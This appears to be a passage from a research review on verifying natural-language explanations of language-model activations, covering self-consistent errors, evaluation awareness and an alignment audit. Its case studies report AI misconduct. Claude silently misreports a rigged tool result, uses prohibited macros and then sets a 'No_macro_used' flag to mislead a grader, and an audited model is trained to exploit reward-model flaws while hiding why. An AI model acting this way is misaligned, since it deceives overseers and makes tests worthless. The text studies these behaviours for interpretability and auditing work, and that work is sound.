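The calculation is the same for right and wrong answers. If the decoder names Steve Martin as the host 20% of the time and many different people the rest of the time, the filter will almost always reject the guess. If it names him 90% of the time regardless of the activation, the filter will usually accept the guess. The secret-word results are good because that oracle's wrong guesses apparently varied. Agreement would be much less useful for the oracle that answered 10 or 12 to every arithmetic problem.

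Secret words are also easy to compare. With longer explanations, someone has to decide whether "a university event" and "a lecture at Cornell" agree, and vague claims will agree most often.

### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied repeated errors in ordinary language models. They asked trivia and science questions and sampled 15 extra answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. A method that measures disagreement among samples detected other errors well, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 across four models and two sets of questions. For self-consistent errors, its AUC was between 0.36 and 0.54.

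This drop follows almost directly from the definition, since the method detects disagreement and these errors have none. The other findings are more informative. In larger models, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. Probes on the model's hidden states were also worse at detecting self-consistent errors. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, a probe's AUC was 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.79 for self-consistent ones.

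Different models tended to make different self-consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made one, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore added a probe on a second model that read the first model's answer. The table shows how well this detected self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions:

| Second model | AUC |
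|---|---|
| None | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.879 |

A model from another family helped slightly more than one of similar size from the same family, but size made the bigger difference.

For activation explanations, the closest equivalent would be a second explainer with a different decoder, which connectors like those in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* make possible. Agreement between two decoders should be stronger evidence than agreement among samples from one. But the 9.6% figure may not apply here, because it concerns factual mistakes, which depend on what each model happened to learn. When an activation lacks a detail, both decoders may fill it in with the same common association, just as two captioning models could both add a fridge to a kitchen.

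### Recurrence across neighboring tokens

All ten samples in the agreement test come from the same activations. Checking whether a claim recurs across several token positions is a somewhat stronger test, because each position has its own activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated each claim from the final token's explanation. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

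However, neighboring activations share most of their context, and the verbalizer applies the same prior to all of them, so it could add a mention of the dynasty's official annals at every token of a text about Korean history. Part of the result may also be due to themes, which are true more often than details and probably recur more often. Comparing recurring and isolated claims of the same specificity would show how much recurrence itself helps predict whether a claim is true.

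A claim that doesn't recur can still be true. In tests by Torrielli and colleagues, NLA explanations omitted a model's secret word at most positions, but the word stood out because other models' secret words appeared far less often. Comparing repetition counts with such a baseline makes them more informative by showing how often the explainer would produce the same claim by default.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar comparison to study cases where Claude Opus 4.6 answered English messages in other languages. They searched the explanations for language names in five transcripts, in which Claude switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The explanations persistently mentioned the language Claude was about to use, starting long before the reply, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. An explainer with a general tendency to mention foreign languages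 wouldn't produce this pattern.

### Checking claims about the model's thinking

Recurrence can show that a claim depends on the activation, but not that the claim describes the model's thinking correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence in each of their case studies.

In the Russian example, the explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This suggests that the word did not prompt the switch. The explanations also led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, which they later found. This evidence strongly supports their account of the cause, but it is weaker support for the claim that Claude took the user for a Russian speaker, because the same training could have taught it to expect a Russian reply without representing anything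 about the user.

In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return a wrong result. A user gave Claude an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to run code. The tool returned 492, but Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude was reading the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

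The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as Claude registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. The attribution graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't test this interpretation.

In a third case, Claude Mythos Preview used macros in a task that prohibited them, then added a variable called "No_macro_used" and set it to true. The explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader. The researchers then studied awareness of grading under simpler conditions, using the prompt that rewards even numbers. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference, Claude gave more odd numbers.

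That experiment had useful controls. A random vector had less effect, and Claude kept answering with numbers. The reward edit also didn't introduce the word "odd", whereas the edited explanation in the rhyme experiment contained the word "mouse", so steering might simply have promoted that word. But the original behavior depends on the size of the reward and on sampling settings, and it apparently doesn't occur through Claude's public interface. The explanations also mentioned a suspicion that this was an alignment test, but the steering experiment didn't check that part.

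| What the explanations suggested | Independent evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude took the user for a Russian speaker | Training data with untranslated responses | Whether Claude represented the user or just expected a Russian reply |
| Claude reused its own answer, 491 | Attribution graph | Whether it registered that it was misreporting the tool |
| Claude knew that even numbers earned a reward | Steering with an edited explanation | Whether it suspected a test |

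The researchers treat explanations as a source of hypotheses, and these cases show that the hypotheses can be good. The cases were selected, though, so they don't show how often a hypothesis from an NLA is right. Šekrst and Geld add that independent checks are easiest to find for ordinary behavior. An auditor who suspects a production model of a hidden goal or strategic deception has no planted answer to compare the explanation with.

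Šekrst and Geld propose a routine test based on the steering experiments. An auditor edits the part of an explanation that describes what an activation does and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the reconstruction score doesn't support that part, and the auditor marks it as unverified. If it does change, the auditor steers the model with the difference and checks whether its behavior changes as the claim predicts.

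Many claims would probably not get past the first step, since changing one specific claim rarely affects the reconstruction. A failed steering attempt would also be hard to interpret, so the test can support a claim better than it can refute one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.6's activation with the one rebuilt from the "mouse" explanation, the rhyme didn't change, but the same replacement consistently worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

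### Three tests of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during the test than in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked in three ways whether explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations track this recognition.

For each transcript, the researchers explained 50 random tokens from Claude's responses. A judge model decided whether each explanation referred to a test, and one such explanation was enough to count the transcript as showing awareness of being tested. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

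Anthropic compared 16 evaluations with real use. The share of transcripts counted as aware of being tested was above 5% on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those Claude never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's announcement reports shares of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for conversations on claude.ai. In a sample of 50 internal coding sessions, two counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

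Because one explanation is enough, these percentages can come from a faint signal. If each explanation independently had probability f of referring to a test, the share of aware transcripts would be

1 − (1 − f)⁵⁰

A share of 26% would then require only about one explanation in 170 (f = 0.6%). The true rate is probably higher, since such explanations are likely to cluster in the same transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a share of 20% doesn't mean Claude thinks it is being tested 20% of the time, and they use the measure only for comparisons.

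Next, they steered the model with a vector computed from the difference between a prompt telling Claude it was being tested and a similar prompt that didn't. In all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it. Of nine further evaluations, six showed almost no awareness to begin with. On the other three, subtracting more of the vector steadily lowered both the NLA measure and Claude's own mentions of testing.

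Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven, although several differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld object that the activations may represent only artificial prompts or benchmark formatting, and this objection applies to all three manipulations. For example, the rewritten chemistry question is more realistic, but it also no longer looks like an exam. The steering vector comes from a prompt about testing, so explanations could mention tests only because the NLA can detect the concept the researchers added.

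Some of the explanations counted as aware fit this weaker reading. Examples include "Consistent with swebench task format" and a reference to a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions). Recognizing a benchmark's format isn't the same as suspecting a test. The remark from the blackmail test about a scenario constructed to manipulate Claude comes much closer to suspicion.

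Researchers could separate the two by varying format and purpose independently, giving Claude both exam-style questions from a student who is revising and realistic requests that the system prompt identifies as a test. If the explanations followed the format, Šekrst and Geld's alternative would look right. If they followed the stated purpose, the case for something like a belief would be stronger, though the activations might only represent what the prompt stated.

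The weaker reading still matters for safety. If Claude has any internal state that differs between tests and real use, its behavior could depend on that state, and test results would then be a poor guide to real use.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also considered asking the model afterward whether the transcript came from a test. They point out that the question could lead the model to a conclusion it hadn't already drawn, and that a deceptive model might lie. A verbalizer receives only one activation and is rewarded for encoding it fully, so it may be more honest than the target model. Šekrst and Geld reply that a full encoding identifies the activation but does not establish what it does.

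### An audit of a misaligned model

An audit can give a clearer answer when researchers have planted the problem themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits flaws in reward models. The fictional Oxford paper in its training data lists 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them while hiding the reason. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model, and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew about these flaws and was exploiting them.

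According to Anthropic's announcement, agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, used the NLA to explain the activations across the response, and found references to known biases of reward models.

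An investigator can use unreliable explanations because a false lead takes only a few more questions to rule out, while one good lead can be enough to find the answer. The lead about reward models was also more credible because a language prior tends to add details that fit the topic, and reward models don't fit a recipe. However, this NLA already had the Oxford paper in its weights, so it might mention reward models regardless of the activations. Running it on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would show how often it does.

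Even with an NLA, agents failed at least 85% of the time and didn't find significantly more of the individual odd behaviors than agents without one. The NLA mainly helped them connect a behavior to its cause. When agents could search the documents from the model's first training stage, they often found the Oxford paper almost at once, and the NLA didn't help. Agents with the complete training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected to find the source of the misalignment. An NLA did raise the success rate of these agents.

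The scoring rules may favor NLAs somewhat. An agent could win by finding internal evidence that the model labeled its own behavior as reward-model bias, and the researchers added a clause that gives such evidence more credit. This seems reasonable, since the conclusion was correct, but an auditor of a production model would still have to check whether the explanation was true.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* provides separate evidence that mostly false explanations can be useful. A judge model that saw only the explanation predicted whether the target model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. The average F1 score over the three outcomes was between 65% and 84% for the four NLAs that Anthropic released, although most claims in their explanations lacked support in the text.

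### From claims about the text to claims about thinking

Researchers can measure how often an NLA is wrong about a text. Šekrst and Geld recommend publishing that error rate and treating it as a minimum for claims about the model's thinking, though they acknowledge that nothing guarantees the two rates are equal. The rate for claims about thinking could well be higher. The verbalizer learned its style from Claude's guesses about what a language model would be "thinking about", so an explanation may describe expectations and intentions only because of that style.

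But the measured rate might also be too pessimistic. Many text details are false because the activation doesn't contain them, but it may contain the target model's current plans. A claim such as "the model suspects a test" is also closer to a theme than to a detail, and NLAs are right about themes much more often. In the secret-word models, when an explanation named one of the three possible words, it was usually the right one. Someone without the list would have a harder time, because they would have to pick the secret out of everything else in the explanation.

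Denamganaï points out that an activation explainer can outperform a reader of the transcript only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. Accuracy on claims about the text therefore measures explainers where people need them least. In Denamganaï's own experiment, true and slightly false accounts were hard to tell apart, but the experiment also used claims about the transcript and didn't test claims about the model's processing.

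Testing whether an explainer can find a planted secret is a more relevant measure, but planted secrets may be unusually easy to find. Training a model to hide one word can leave traces in its activations even on unrelated topics. A plan that a production model forms during a single reply may affect only a few tokens, so an explainer that finds the planted word could easily miss the plan.
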